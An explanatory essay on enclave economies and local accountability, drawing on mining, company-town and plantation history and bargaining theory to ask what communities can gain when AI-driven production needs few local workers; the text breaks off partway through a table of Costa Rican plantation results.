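# Enclave economies and public accountability when AI production needs few local workers

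## What an enclave economy is

An enclave economy is an industry that operates in a place but has few ties to the local economy through jobs, purchases or ownership. The textbook case is a foreign-owned mine in a remote district. The company flies in its engineers, imports its machines, ships the ore abroad and pays its profits to shareholders elsewhere. People near the mine live with its dust and truck traffic, and some find work there as guards, cooks or cleaners.

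Around 1950, economists began to describe mines and plantations in poor countries as enclaves. In *Encore for the Enclave*, Phelps, Atienza and Arias (2015) want to revive the term, and suggest that it may also fit some tourist resorts, offshore financial centers and export processing zones, where factories operate under special customs and tax rules. Interest in enclaves extends beyond economics because jobs also give workers leverage over their employers. A firm that depends on a town's workers loses money when they strike or leave. According to the theory of the rentier state, a state funded mainly by outside payments such as oil revenue, a government that depends on workers' taxes also has a reason to listen to them. Enclaves show what a community can still get when the industry on its land hardly needs its labor. If AI comes to do much of the work that people now do, many more communities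 could be in that position.

### Where the idea came from

The usual starting point is the economist Hans Singer's article "The Distribution of Gains between Investing and Borrowing Countries", published in May 1950 (Toye and Toye, 2012, *The Origins and Interpretation of the Prebisch-Singer Thesis*). In Singer's view, a foreign-owned mine was part of the host country only geographically. Its orders for machinery, the skills it built up and the profits available for reinvestment all went to the investing country, so a poor country could export more every year and change very little.

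*The export economies* (Levin, 1960) examines Peru's guano age, a century earlier, when the country relied on selling seabird droppings as fertilizer. The Peruvian state owned the deposits, foreign merchants sold the guano, and a small workforce, much of it indentured labor from China, dug it out. The book compares Peru with Burma, whose rice-marketing board it gives as an example of a "modern revolt" against the older pattern. A marketing board is a state agency that buys a crop from growers at a price it sets, sells it abroad and keeps the difference. Both countries drew public money from an export trade, but hardly any Peruvians worked in the guano trade, while a whole peasantry grew Burma's rice.

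In *Dependency and development in Latin America* (1979, first published in Spanish a decade earlier), the sociologists Cardoso and Faletto asked who controlled production. They treated the colonial enclave as an extreme case of dependence, in which decisions about what a place produces follow the interests of richer economies. Archetti, Cammack and Roberts (1987), in *Dependency and Development*, point out that foreign ownership seems to define an enclave in this account more than physical barriers or distance do.

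The concept of an enclave economy is also political. In a passage that the Uruguayan newspaper La Mañana reprinted, Cardoso and Faletto describe two routes to an enclave. In some countries, local producers lost their place when the business came to need more capital and technical knowledge than they had. In others, such as the mainland countries of the Caribbean, local producers had only ever had a marginal place in world trade. Either way, some domestic group had to become strong enough at home to agree with the foreign companies on the terms for operating there, but that group did not have to include the miners or their neighbors.

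More recent accounts of enclaves are harsher. *Gold and godfathers* (Geenen, 2019) discusses two of them. In 2005, the anthropologist James Ferguson described investment that goes to secured mineral sites and skips the territory between them. In 2009, Tania Murray Li added that investors may want the land and what lies under it but have no use for the people who live there. Earlier critics had mostly assumed that people who lost their land would at least become cheap labor.

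The economists Mike Morris, Raphael Kaplinsky and David Kaplan called the enclave concept an anachronism, because mining companies now contract out much of their work and local firms can compete for it. Phelps and colleagues agree that mines are less closed off than they were, but doubt that the surrounding district gains much. In Chile, which supplies almost a third of the world's copper exports, mining camps have replaced the old company towns. Workers commute to the camps from far away, and contractors cluster in the regional cities or in the capital, Santiago. Phelps and colleagues also note that an enclave that produced lasting local growth would stop being an enclave. Whether an industry is an enclave is therefore a matter of degree, which depends on how much of its money stays in the local economy.

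### Linkages, and where one mine's money goes

The economist Albert Hirschman supplied the terms for measuring how closely an industry is tied to the rest of the economy. A linkage, in Hirschman's broad sense, exists when one activity creates pressure or opportunity for another to start. Production linkages run backward to suppliers (a mine buys explosives, so someone opens an explosives plant) and forward to processors (a smelter opens to use the ore). Consumption linkages arise when people who earn their living from the industry spend their pay. *A Taxonomy of Linkages* (Progressive Economics, 2013) describes the fiscal linkage as the government's capture of resource rent, a term explained below. The resource curse is the disputed claim that resource wealth tends to worsen growth, government or democracy. Ross's review, *The Political Economy of the Resource Curse*, lists weak linkages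 between the resource sector and the rest of the economy among the four most prominent economic explanations for it.

Geenen reports African Development Bank figures showing that mining companies, on average, devote 15 to 20 percent of their spending to royalties and taxes, about the same to returns to investors, 1 percent to social projects, and 50 to 65 percent to employment, infrastructure and purchases. An imaginary mine that brings in and pays out $100 million a year in roughly those proportions illustrates these categories in money. The split between payroll and suppliers, and the amounts that stay in the district, are assumptions chosen to resemble a remote mine.

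| Where the money goes | Total ($ million) | Stays in the district ($ million) | Linkage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll | 15 | 5 | Consumption |
| Suppliers and infrastructure | 48 | 6 | Production |
| Social projects | 1 | 1 | None of the three |
| Taxes and royalties | 18 | 1 | Fiscal |
| Investors | 18 | 0 | None |
| Total | 100 | 13 | |

The district keeps 13 cents of each dollar, and some of that leaves again when a miner buys an imported motorbike or a local caterer buys rice from the capital. The mine has no forward linkages because the ore leaves unprocessed. If the company doubled its local hiring, so that residents earned $10 million of the payroll, the district's total would rise to $18 million. If instead the national government sent back half of the $17 million in taxes that went to the capital, the total would rise to $21.5 million. If the company automated every local job, the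 total would fall to $8 million.

On these numbers, a transfer from the treasury could more than replace the lost wages. But most of the argument about enclaves depends on whether a district without the jobs could obtain such a transfer and keep it.

Mines hire few people for reasons that are hard to change by law. They need a lot of capital and specialized skills, and Geenen notes that their demand for workers is strong during construction but drops once production begins. Rules that require companies to buy or hire locally, known as local content policies, can raise the figures in the middle column of the table, but they do not determine who gets the money. Geenen concludes from almost 600 interviews and focus groups around four gold-mining concessions in Ghana and the Democratic Republic of the Congo that local power holders use contracts and jobs to reward supporters and buy off opponents.

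Hirschman expected the fiscal linkage to be strongest where other linkages were missing, because a foreign-owned enclave has few local political allies and should be easy to tax. Horesh's *Where have all the Linkages Gone?* checks this against Ghana in 1960, comparing enclave-type mines with a cocoa industry of small farmers. Mining exports were worth 56 million New Cedis and were taxed at about 7 percent, while cocoa exports were worth 135 million and were taxed at over 30 percent. Tax per person employed was about the same in both industries, roughly 80 New Cedis, which implies that cocoa employed about ten times as many people. Profits sent abroad and savings remitted from salaries may have taken more than a third of the mines' export earnings. One year in one country cannot show that a large workforce causes a large tax take, but it does show that governments may tax an enclave lightly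 even when it has few local allies.

Hirschman warned that fiscal linkage requires a government to invest productively as well as to tax, and that easy revenue tends to arrive before anyone has a sound plan for spending it.

### Resource rent and the ways to collect it

Resource rent is the revenue left after all production costs, including a normal return on capital, which is what investors could have earned elsewhere at similar risk. In the example, the mine sells $100 million of ore and spends $64 million on payroll, suppliers and social projects. If a normal return is $10 million, the rent is $26 million. In principle, a government could take all of it and the mine would still be worth running, since the ore cannot move to another country. Here the government takes $18 million, and the investors keep $8 million on top of their normal return.

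Governments have four main ways to collect revenue from an enclave. A royalty is a payment to the owner of the resource, usually a share of the value extracted. A profit tax takes a share of what remains after costs. A property tax is charged on the assessed value of land, buildings and equipment, and in many countries it goes to local government. Under public ownership, the state owns some or all of the company and receives its share of the profits directly, as Chile does with Codelco, the country's largest copper producer.

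These behave differently when prices move. Suppose the $18 million consists of a 5 percent royalty ($5 million), $1 million in property tax and a 40 percent tax on the remaining $30 million of profit ($12 million). If the ore price falls by a fifth and costs don't change, sales drop to $80 million. The royalty falls to $4 million and the profit tax to $4.4 million, while the property tax stays at $1 million. The government still collects $9.4 million, but the rent is now only $6 million, so investors earn less than a normal return. Royalties and property taxes give a government steady income and are fairly simple to check, but they squeeze a mine in bad years. Profit taxes follow the rent more closely, but officials have to audit the company's costs, and a multinational firm has many ways to inflate them. A public shareholding of a quarter would have brought in another $4.5 million in the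 good year, and perhaps a board seat with access to the accounts.

### Bargaining power, tax capture and accountability

Discussions of enclaves often confuse three outcomes for the people around them. Bargaining power is the ability to win better terms because the other side would lose by refusing. Tax capture is how much of an industry's value governments collect, and which governments collect it. Accountability is the ability of affected people to get information from firms or officials and to penalize them.

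A place can have any one of these alone. If the imaginary mine is in a district of 20,000 people and a national law sends the district half of the royalty, $2.5 million a year, the district has tax capture with neither of the others. The council did not negotiate that sum, cannot raise it, and receives it whether or not it publishes its accounts. If there is no such law but the only road to the mine runs through the district, residents can stop the trucks, so the company settles with whoever controls the roadblock, perhaps with a haulage contract for a chief's relatives. The district then has bargaining power, though its treasury gets nothing and most residents never learn the terms. If the district has neither the road nor the royalty, but a statute forces the company to publish its water tests and a court fines it when the river turns acid, residents can find out what the company did and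 make it pay. They still have no say over whether the mine expands.

*Dutch Disease and the Resource Curse* (Menon and Rodgers, 2026) reviews research from India in which unexpected rises in the value of local minerals led voters to elect more politicians with criminal records. Those politicians committed further crimes when values kept rising during their time in office, so control over officials weakened as local mineral wealth grew. Residents fared much better under an Indian law, also covered in the review, that makes mining companies put a fixed share of profits into nearby communities and lets community leaders help decide how to spend it.

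How much tax governments collect from resource exports also varies more than geology can explain. *Using Natural Resources for Development* (Venables 2016) compiles figures for 2006 to 2010. Oil made up 89 percent of Chad's exports and supplied 67 percent of its government's revenue, while copper made up 72 percent of Zambia's exports and supplied 4 percent. Part of the gap reflects how little else Chad had to tax, so these percentages are only a rough guide to how much of the rent each state took. Still, a government that gets only 4 percent of its revenue from its dominant export has either agreed to very generous terms or failed to collect the tax it was owed.

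These national figures leave out the district. A company and a ministry can answer to the nation through elections, audits and published contracts, yet give people living beside the mine no way to hold them to account. Chile is a highly centralized state of some 17 million people, almost 40 percent of them in Santiago. Phelps and colleagues describe old company towns that sent modest taxes to the central government and little or nothing to local government. Under the newer camps they describe, the central government still collects the tax and may or may not return some of it to the mining region. Most Chilean voters could be satisfied with this arrangement even if the mining region had good reason to complain.

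Accountability to the host community can fail even when a company deals with it every day. The entry on mining in the Open Encyclopedia of Anthropology describes large mines that take over the role of the state, providing roads, clinics and policing, so that residents depend on an organization they cannot vote out. Using contractors and subcontractors spreads the blame when something goes wrong. It is often unclear who may speak for "the community", since a company seeking local consent can turn an old clan or tribe into a new political body that shuts some members out.

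### The three parts of AI production

The enclave idea fits some parts of the AI industry much better than others. The first part is data centers, the buildings full of computers on which companies train and run AI models. The second is the firms that develop the models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. The third is the workplaces where AI does tasks that people used to do, such as call centers, accounting departments, and software teams.

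Data centers most resemble an enclave. Each one is in a particular county, costs a great deal, and relies on specialized equipment made elsewhere. As with a mine, many workers build it and few run it. Its output leaves by cable, and the profits go to shareholders who mostly live somewhere else. But a mine has to be where the ore is, while a company can often choose among many sites for a data center. This weakens the host county's position from the start, because the county seldom owns anything that would yield a rent like the one in the example. The exceptions are places with scarce assets such as spare electricity, water or a quick connection to the grid.

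Where they are based, the model developers look more like the opposite of an enclave. They gather in a few cities, pay high salaries, and attract suppliers, investors and rival firms. A country that only buys their services is closer to the case Singer described, because its spending goes abroad and the skills and follow-on industries develop there.

A workplace that adopts AI can lose economic ties to its town without becoming a geographical enclave. An insurance office that replaces its clerks with AI stays on the same street, but its consumption linkage weakens because it no longer pays the wages that the clerks spent nearby. The government also loses the taxes on those wages. An industry with strong local ties can lose them this way without changing owners, and this may be the more likely way for most people to encounter the problem.

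## Theories linking local workers to public bargaining power

If an insurance office can shed its clerks without moving or changing owners, it matters how much of the town's influence over the office came from the clerks. Social scientists have offered several theories. One is that workers have influence because they can stop production. Another is that governments that depend on taxes have to bargain with the people who pay them. A third, which is more about investment than jobs, is that the host can ask for more once a firm has built something it can't move. An opposing argument is that people who rely on a firm for work may be afraid to refuse it anything.

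### Workers who can stop production

In the best-known version of the strike argument, Mitchell (2009) argues in *Carbon democracy* that the way people dug and moved coal helped bring about mass democracy in Europe and North America. By the late nineteenth century, industrial cities depended on coal from a few fields, which reached them along a few railways, canals and ports. Large numbers of workers had to gather at the junctions. Miners were also unusually independent because they worked in pairs underground, out of sight of managers, and usually decided where to cut. Between 1881 and 1905, American coal miners went on strike about three times as often as the average for major industries. When a strike spread to the railways and docks, factories and homes ran short of fuel. In Mitchell's account, this threat helped push industrialists and their political allies to accept welfare programs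 and universal suffrage.

Oil needed fewer workers than coal to supply the same energy, because underground pressure brings it to the surface. Its workers stayed above ground, where managers could watch them. Pipelines and pumping stations replaced many railway workers, and tankers could change course at sea, so a company that lost one oilfield to a strike could supply its customers from another. From the 1920s on, companies exported 60 to 80 percent of the world's oil, while the exported share of coal settled at about 15 percent. After the Second World War, American planners put scarce steel and Marshall Plan money into a pipeline from Saudi Arabia to the Mediterranean, partly to weaken Europe's coal miners.

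A few workers can still stop production if they are in the right place. Mitchell gives the example of Iraq, where the Communist Party concentrated its organizing on K3, a pumping station where the pipeline from Kirkuk split into branches to Haifa and Tripoli. K3 also supplied the gasoline that ran other pumping stations. During the uprising of 1948, its workers shut it down and posted guards so that no fuel got out. After two weeks, the company surrounded the station with machine guns and armored cars and cut off the food. The strikers set out to march 250 kilometers to Baghdad, but police trapped them at Fallujah. They went back to work, and their leaders went to prison.

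A small workforce could therefore halt the oil but could not protect itself from the response. Having many workers may matter more for surviving a strike than for stopping production, since it is harder to starve out or arrest a whole coalfield of miners. A larger workforce is also harder to replace. When Palestinian workers struck at the port, railway and refinery in Haifa in 1936, the British brought in navy engineers to run the trains and Jewish workers to run the port and refinery.

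A company with a second source of supply can wait out a strike. Morris (2021), in a student thesis on the Mine-Mill union in Montana, attributes the union's loss of leverage there to automation, which reduced the number of workers who could strike, and to the Anaconda company's growing investment in Chile, which made strikes by its copper miners in Butte less costly and let the company sit them out.

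Workers who strike successfully do not necessarily win anything for other people in their communities. Saudi oil workers tried to in 1956, when they held a general strike calling for a constitution and the right to form political parties and unions. Aramco, the American-owned company that held the oil concession, identified the leaders to the Saudi security forces, who imprisoned or deported them. Workers' power to stop production also did not always protect democracy. Mitchell himself lists the Ruhr among the great coalfields, but its miners did not prevent the end of German democracy in 1933.

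### Governments that need taxpayers

The second mechanism is taxation. Bates and Lien (1985), in *A note on taxation, development, and representative government*, propose that a government in need of revenue may do best by bargaining with the people whose assets it wants to tax. It defers to their views on policy, and in return they pay more willingly. Taxpayers get better terms as their assets become more mobile.

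In an invented case, a king taxes the wealth of two groups at 20 percent a year. Landowners hold $100 million in fields, and merchants hold $100 million in goods and coin. Both oppose a war the king is planning. If he fights it anyway, the landowners still owe $20 million a year because they can't move their fields abroad. The merchants ship half their wealth abroad, and the king loses $10 million a year in taxes. He therefore has much more reason to consult the merchants about the war than to consult the landowners.

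On this theory, paying tax gives people influence only if they have some way to withhold it. A clerk whose employer deducts tax from every paycheck can move away, work less or vote for someone else, but cannot easily hide the money. A company choosing among several counties can, like the merchants, take its taxes elsewhere. Bates and Lien drew on the rise of parliaments in Western Europe, but they also meant their model to explain how some parts of the private sector gain control over public policy. A county that replaces the taxes of a thousand clerks with the taxes of one mobile company may become more responsive to the company.

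Taxpayers and officials also cooperate less than the model implies. Moore (2023), in *Tax and the Governance Dividend*, thinks dependence on broad taxation probably makes governments more responsive over the long run of history. He adds that governments can use their control over tax collection to divide citizens. For example, a government might exempt its supporters and send inspectors to its critics.

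Rentier-state theory applies the tax argument to governments that hardly need taxpayers. The Iranian economist Hossein Mahdavy developed the idea in 1970, using Iran as his main case. Beblawi (1987), writing about the Arab world, added that the government is the main recipient of the rent in such a state, and that only a few people produce the rent while most only distribute or spend it. Giacomo Luciani, who edited a book on the subject with Beblawi, contrasted "allocation states", which mainly spend income from abroad, with "production states", which have to tax their own economies.

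The theory is that a government with enough oil money doesn't need to tax, and untaxed citizens have less reason to watch what it does. The government can also spend the money on jobs and favors. Bhavnani, Fasolin and Lupu (2026), in *Oil Windfalls and a Conditional Political Resource Curse*, note that this makes citizens accountable to politicians when it should be the reverse. They expect the damage mainly where legislatures, courts and auditors are too weak to catch politicians who misuse the money. Researchers still dispute the cross-country evidence, partly because politicians choose how much oil to pump.

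A large workforce does not prevent the rentier problem. Chile's nitrate industry, which exported minerals for fertilizer and explosives, employed so many people that other industries complained of labor shortages. Yet Mamalakis (1967), in *The American Copper Companies and the Chilean Government, 1920-1967*, finds that mining supplied up to 75 percent of government revenue in the nitrate era, and that agriculture and other industries escaped taxes they had previously paid. Those industries refused to give up this privilege when nitrate collapsed in the 1930s. The government that took office at the end of the decade had close ties to the landed aristocracy and turned to the copper companies for revenue instead.

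An enclave that employs few people and pays little tax leaves a government as dependent on its other citizens as before. Copper dominated Zambia's exports but supplied 4 percent of government revenue, so Zambia was not a rentier state on those figures. Low employment produces the rentier problem only when the enclave also pays the government a lot, so collecting more tax from an enclave can weaken accountability even as it raises revenue.

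### Money the investor cannot take back

A company deciding where to build a mine can still walk away. Once it has dug the shaft and built the smelter, that spending is sunk because the company can't take them elsewhere, and the government can raise taxes a good deal before leaving becomes the cheaper option. Raymond Vernon named this shift in power the obsolescing bargain in *Sovereignty at Bay*, his 1971 book on multinational companies. Eden, Lenway and Schuler (2004), in *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model*, explain that the host country also gains power as its officials and engineers learn the business, local firms appear that could take over, and large profits sent abroad make the original deal look worse to the public.

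Chilean copper fits the theory closely. Moran's *Nuevo trato a las materias primas* reproduces Vernon's figures for Chile's share of the foreign companies' profits there, which rose from 16 percent in 1930 to 28 percent in 1940, 58 percent in 1950 and 69 percent in 1955. Chile was getting much better terms even as the companies employed fewer of its people. According to Mamalakis, employment in the large American-owned mines fell by two-fifths, from 24,770 in 1943 to 14,320 in 1954.

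The taxes probably contributed to the job losses. Mamalakis argues that they and an exchange rate that made Chilean labor expensive in dollars pushed the companies to use less labor. The companies also invested little in the mines, though they had invested little in the 1930s too, when taxes were light. By 1952 Chile's share of world copper output had fallen to 13 percent. The government lowered the taxes in 1955. TIME's news report *CHILE* put the old levies at 85 percent of operating income. The new law set a basic rate of 50 percent, plus a 25 percent surtax that would shrink as a company produced more. Chile had much more power over existing mines than over the new ones it wanted.

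Companies also learned to protect themselves. In 1971, Chile nationalized the mines of two American companies, Anaconda and Kennecott. Kennecott had spent the previous years building alliances at home and abroad. Eden and colleagues say that it obtained nearly full compensation, while Anaconda, which had no domestic allies, received nothing. They may overstate Kennecott's compensation. Moran (1973), in *Transnational Strategies of Protection and Defense by Multinational Corporations*, records at least $93 million in compensation, but also a company claim of about $178 million for equity that Chile had not paid for.

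Owning the mine helps a host country only if mining is the part of the business that competitors would find hardest to enter. In Moran's analysis, this was largely true of extraction in copper and oil. In bananas, the hardest part to enter was shipping and distribution, so United Fruit could sell plantations to local growers and keep control of the trade. After Bolivia nationalized its tin mines in 1952, it still had to send its hard-to-smelt ore to smelters in England and Texas that the former owners controlled.

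The obsolescing bargain has predicted outcomes less well outside natural resources. Factories are smaller and easier to move, and a manufacturer that keeps bringing in new technology stays useful to its host country. Eden and colleagues report that most scholars of international business had abandoned the model by the early 2000s. Governments seldom bargained over entry any more, and where they did, it was mostly cities competing for the same investment.

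### Fear of losing the jobs

Local jobs can also weaken a community's bargaining power by making it dependent on the employer. In Chile, the wages and purchases of the copper companies largely sustained the northern desert provinces and O'Higgins, the province around the El Teniente mine. The companies deliberately pointed out that higher taxes might hurt these places, and Mamalakis writes that the provinces quietly and effectively lobbied the central government on behalf of the American mines. The government in Santiago could press the companies harder than the mining provinces wanted, partly because the capital had less to lose if a mine closed.

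Officials can use an industry's low employment against it in negotiations. In the 1940s, when Lebanon was negotiating over the pipeline from Saudi Arabia, Kamal Junblat, the deputy to the economy minister, questioned why the new company should get generous terms. He pointed to an earlier pipeline that ended at Tripoli, on the Lebanese coast. Two million tons of oil passed through the city each year, yet a single cotton mill there employed four times as many people as the oil terminal and refinery together.

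The argument was sound, but Junblat lost. According to Mitchell, the Americans secured his removal from office during the final negotiations. In Syria, where parliament refused to ratify the pipeline agreement, the oil companies had the CIA organize a coup, and the new military government completed the deal. A community with little to lose can refuse more easily, but it also needs the legal authority to refuse and some assurance that the other side will respect it.

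### Putting the theories into one formula

A simple bargaining model shows how these forces combine. It comes from the mathematician John Nash, who published it in 1950. A firm and a community can create something together worth S, and each has a fallback, which is what it would get if they failed to agree. Call the firm's fallback F and the community's C. If the community receives x, it gains x − C from the deal, and the firm gains S − x − F. Nash's solution is the division that makes the product of the two gains as large as possible. Since the two gains always add up to S − F − C, their product is largest when they are equal, which gives

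x = C + ½(S − F − C).

The community gets its fallback plus half of the two sides' combined gain from the deal. The figures below are invented and can be read as millions of dollars a year.

| Situation | S | F | C | Community gets | Firm gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm can easily build elsewhere | 100 | 80 | 0 | 10 | 90 |
| Firm has already built here | 100 | 20 | 0 | 40 | 60 |
| Firm can leave, and the town fears for its jobs | 100 | 80 | −10 | 5 | 95 |

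In the first row, the firm could earn 80 in another county, so the deal adds only 20, and the community gets half of that, or 10. If a rival county offered the firm better terms, F would rise. At F = 95, the community's share would fall to 2.5.

The second row shows the obsolescing bargain. The firm now has equipment it can't move, which cuts its fallback to 20 and quadruples the community's share. The firm earns 60, less than the 80 it could have earned elsewhere. If it had expected this, it would have needed a promise that the community would never take more than 20, or enough years of good terms first. Ignoring interest, a firm that earns 90 in the early years and 60 in the later ones needs 20 good years out of 30 to match what it could have earned elsewhere. This is one reason investors ask for long tax agreements before they build.

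In the third row, the town would lose 10 if talks failed, perhaps because the firm would close a plant it already runs there. The town therefore accepts 5. A town with few jobs at stake has a fallback closer to zero and gets closer to 10.

A strike lowers both sides' fallbacks. Suppose the firm has already built, so F is 20 and C is 0. A long strike would cost the firm 30 and the town 20 in wages, which makes F −10 and C −20. The town's share rises only from 40 to 45 because the strike hurts both sides. If a few dozen pump operators could do the same damage to the firm while giving up only 2 in wages, the share would be 54. By this arithmetic, a small indispensable crew bargains better than a large workforce. The men at K3 had that advantage, but the formula does not account for the armored cars sent against them.

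The rule also treats the community as one person, but the 54 in the last example might go entirely to the pump operators or to a relative of the mayor. Bhaumik, Estrin and Narula (2023), in *Integrating host‑country political heterogeneity into MNE–state bargaining*, similarly criticize research on multinational companies and states for paying close attention to differences among firms while largely ignoring political differences inside the host country. The rule also assumes that both sides know each other's fallbacks and bargain equally well. A county with one part-time lawyer may believe a company's false claim that it has a rival site.

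Finally, the formula gives the total the community receives, but not the form it takes. Wages above what workers could earn elsewhere count toward the 10, and so do taxes.

### What the theories predict when local employment is low

The strike theory predicts worse terms for workers, and for any neighbors who relied on their support, wherever a firm can run without local staff or replace them quickly. The exception is a few workers in jobs the firm can't do without. The firm has a strong reason to pay them well, automate their jobs or build a second site.

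The tax theory's predictions depend on who pays and whether they can leave. If wages shrink and a mobile company becomes the main taxpayer, officials should defer more to the company. If the company can't leave and pays a great deal, officials can ignore both the company and the voters. Residents keep their influence where the government still needs their taxes, or where elections, courts and auditors are strong enough to hold officials accountable even when it doesn't.

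According to the theory of the obsolescing bargain, employment should make little direct difference to the host's bargaining power. The host's terms should improve after construction, most of all where the firm has invested the most in assets it can't remove. For a data center, those assets are the building and the power connection. The computers wear out or become outdated within several years, and each time the company replaces them, it can choose to spend the money somewhere else.

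The theory of job dependence predicts that places with few jobs at stake will refuse more projects and demand more from those they accept. This should apply most clearly to a new project in a town that is doing well without it. A town where an existing employer is automating is in a harder position, because for some years the employer may have too few workers left for a strike to do much damage but still enough for residents to fear a closure.

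## Company towns, where firms needed many local workers

In a company town, one firm employs most of the workers and often owns their homes. A company town is nearly the opposite of an enclave, because the firm can't operate without a large local workforce. Jobs alone did not guarantee these communities power over the firm. Many got housing, schools and clinics that neighboring places lacked, and some of their workers fought major strikes. But the same employers could evict strikers, and could keep a problem out of local politics while hardly mentioning it.

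### Employer and landlord at Pullman

In 1880 the Pullman company, which built and ran railway sleeping cars, bought pasture about fourteen miles from its Chicago offices and put up a factory. Beside it, the company built 2,200 homes, a hotel, a church, schools, a library, a theater and rooms that it rented to shopkeepers. It owned the streets, sold residents gas and water, and pumped their sewage to a farm where it grew celery and cabbages for market. About 12,000 people lived in the town, all as tenants. Chicago later absorbed the area and its school board ran the schools, but the board rented its classrooms from the company. Residents had to take complaints about the drains, the rent or the foreman to the same firm.

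This arrangement became a serious problem in the depression of 1893. According to the United States Strike Commission's report *The Pullman Strike*, the company cut wages by about 25 percent on average between September 1893 and May 1894 but did not reduce managers' salaries or workers' rents. For example, a worker who had earned $40 a month and paid $15 in rent would have earned $30 after the cut, so the amount left for food and everything else would have fallen by 40 percent, from $25 to $15.

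The commission also found that rents in Pullman were 20 to 25 percent higher than for similar homes in Chicago and nearby towns, leaving aside the town's appearance and good sanitation. The company replied that it made little money on the housing. In its own account, *The Strike at Pullman*, the company said it had set rents to earn 6 percent on its investment. George Pullman later put the actual return at 3.82 percent, in a statement reproduced in the Illinois State Museum's *In a House Divided, 1850-1890*. Both sides could have been right, since parks and paved streets cost a lot and tenants might have preferred a cheaper home without them.

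Workers were free to live elsewhere, but the Strike Commission found that fear of losing their jobs kept them in Pullman while the company had empty homes to fill. Workers believed the company favored its tenants when work was short.

Pullman's workers went on strike on May 11, 1894. According to the National Park Service's *The Strike of 1894*, this hurt the company less than they had hoped because it could rely on income from sleeping cars it had already leased out. The company closed the factory and refused arbitration. The American Railway Union, which had 150,000 members, then told them to stop handling Pullman cars, and rail traffic across the country stalled. Like the pump operators at K3 in Iraq, the railway workers could do far more damage than the number of people in the original dispute would suggest.

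They met a similar response. The federal government obtained a court order against the boycott, sent troops to Chicago without the consent of the governor of Illinois, and jailed the union's leaders. On July 7, national guardsmen fired into crowds and killed up to 30 people, according to a park brochure kept by NPS History. The boycott had collapsed by mid-July. Pullman's workers got their jobs back only by promising never to join a union again.

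The company instead lost its town in court, after the Illinois attorney general sued it for exceeding its charter. The charter, an 1867 law, allowed it to make, buy and use railway cars and to own the land it needed for that business. The company argued that it had needed the houses to attract skilled workers, since there were only about 25 dwellings within two miles when it bought the land. In 1898 the Illinois Supreme Court rejected this, reasoning that private builders and shopkeepers would have come on their own because Chicago was close and had good rail connections. The judges also thought it was bad public policy for one corporation to own all of a town's streets, schools, churches and homes. They distinguished Pullman from mines and lumber mills, whose remote locations could make company housing necessary.

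The National Park Service adds that most of the town was sold in 1907 and that residents had the first chance to buy. The ruling didn't strengthen the workers' position in the factory, and in 1904 the company locked out its union members and easily defeated them. A state official and a court that did not depend on the company freed the town's residents from their landlord, but the process took more than a decade.

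### Coal miners and the company store

Remote coal camps fit the judges' exception. Many American coal companies owned the only houses near the mine and also ran the store. Some paid wages partly in scrip, tokens that they issued and accepted at their stores. The 1955 hit song "Sixteen Tons" describes a miner in debt to the company store.

Fishback (1986), in *Did Coal Miners "Owe Their Souls to the Company Store"?*, found that company stores in the nonunion coalfields of the early 1900s generally charged about the same as independent stores nearby, and that miners were generally not in debt to them. Prices could be higher at isolated mines, though higher wages may have made up for this. Companies may have wanted to exploit their customers, but they had to compete for workers with other mines in the same area. The blog post *Unfettered*, on Bet On It, quotes a later survey of the evidence,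 which found that company houses rented for about the same as homes in many cities, or less. It also notes that a mine would struggle to recruit if its workers wrote home about how bad life was there.

The historian Lou Martin takes a darker view in *Coal company scrip paid to miners often left them deep in debt*, an article in the payroll company ADP's magazine. The two accounts conflict less than their titles suggest. Fishback described the usual case and found that conditions varied with how badly the mines needed workers, so many families in remote camps or in bad years could still have been in debt.

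The argument for the company store depends on miners being able to leave. The economist Milton Friedman made the general point in 1962 that other employers protect a worker from coercion by his own, in a passage that Naidu and Carr quote in their work on employers' power. Economists call a market with a single buyer a monopsony, and an isolated company town is the standard example in labor. Boal and Ransom explain in *Monopsony in American Labor Markets* that such a buyer can lower the price it pays by buying less.

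An example shows how to detect this power. A mine employs 100 workers at $2 a day and wants one more. If it has to raise everyone's pay by one cent to attract him, he costs the mine $2.01 in his own wages plus $1 in raises for the others, or $3.01 in total. The mine will hire him only if he adds at least that much revenue, so workers who produce about $3 a day earn only $2. In general,

revenue added by the last worker = wage × (1 + e),

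where e is the percentage by which pay must rise to attract 1 percent more workers. Here e is 0.5. If miners can easily switch between mines, a tiny raise is enough to bring in another worker, e is close to zero, and workers earn nearly all of what they add.

Boal (1995), in *Testing for Employer Monopsony in Turn-of-the-Century Coal Mining*, estimated the gap between wages and the value of an additional worker's output in nonunion coal counties in West Virginia from 1897 to 1932. The gap was modest in the short run and very small in the long run, so coal operators had little power, if any, to hold wages down. A few very isolated camps could have differed from their county's average, but the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that company towns generally trapped their workers.

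Neither economist's results settle whether miners could challenge the company while they stayed. A miner who quit or went on strike could lose his house along with his job. In May 1920, private detectives working for a coal company evicted union miners' families from company houses in Matewan, West Virginia, and ten people died in the gunfight that followed. The chance of a job at the next mine helped keep a miner's wages up but gave him no say in how the company ran the camp.

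### Schools and hospitals on banana plantations

The best measurements of what a dominant employer did for its workers' families come from Costa Rica, where an American firm, the United Fruit Company, grew bananas from 1899 to 1984. It held almost 9 percent of the country's land and required its workers to live on the plantations. A resident might be born in the company's hospital, go to its school, shop at its store and be taken to the cemetery on its railway.

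Comparing plantation districts with the rest of the country would be misleading, because the company chose flat, fertile land. *Multinationals, Monopsony, and Local Development* (Méndez and Van Patten, 2022) avoids this problem by using a stretch of the plantation border that depended little on the company's choices. In 1904 the government settled a dispute over land near the Caribbean coast by drawing the border along the Reventazón River. The border follows the river only roughly, because splitting the private plots that straddled the river would have been expensive, so officials assigned each plot whole to one side. The law also barred the company from buying the disputed land back.

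Hardly anyone had lived in the area before the company came, and elevation, slope and temperature were about the same on both sides of the border. Families just inside and just outside it should therefore have differed mainly in whether the company ran the area where they lived. In a 2020 draft of the paper, Méndez-Chacón and Van Patten compared about 8,800 households within five kilometers of the border, a method called a regression discontinuity design, using the censuses of 1973, 1984, 2000 and 2011. They counted a household as poor if it fell short on at least one of four basic needs.

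| Outcome | Share of all households compared (%) | Difference inside the company's land (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Inadequate housing | 17.6 | −9.5 |
| Inadequate sanitation | 6.0 | −1.6 |
| Inadequate education | 23.5 | −5.7 |
| Inadequate consumption | 20.0 | −5.9 |
| Poor (at least one of these) | 48.1 | −12.4 |

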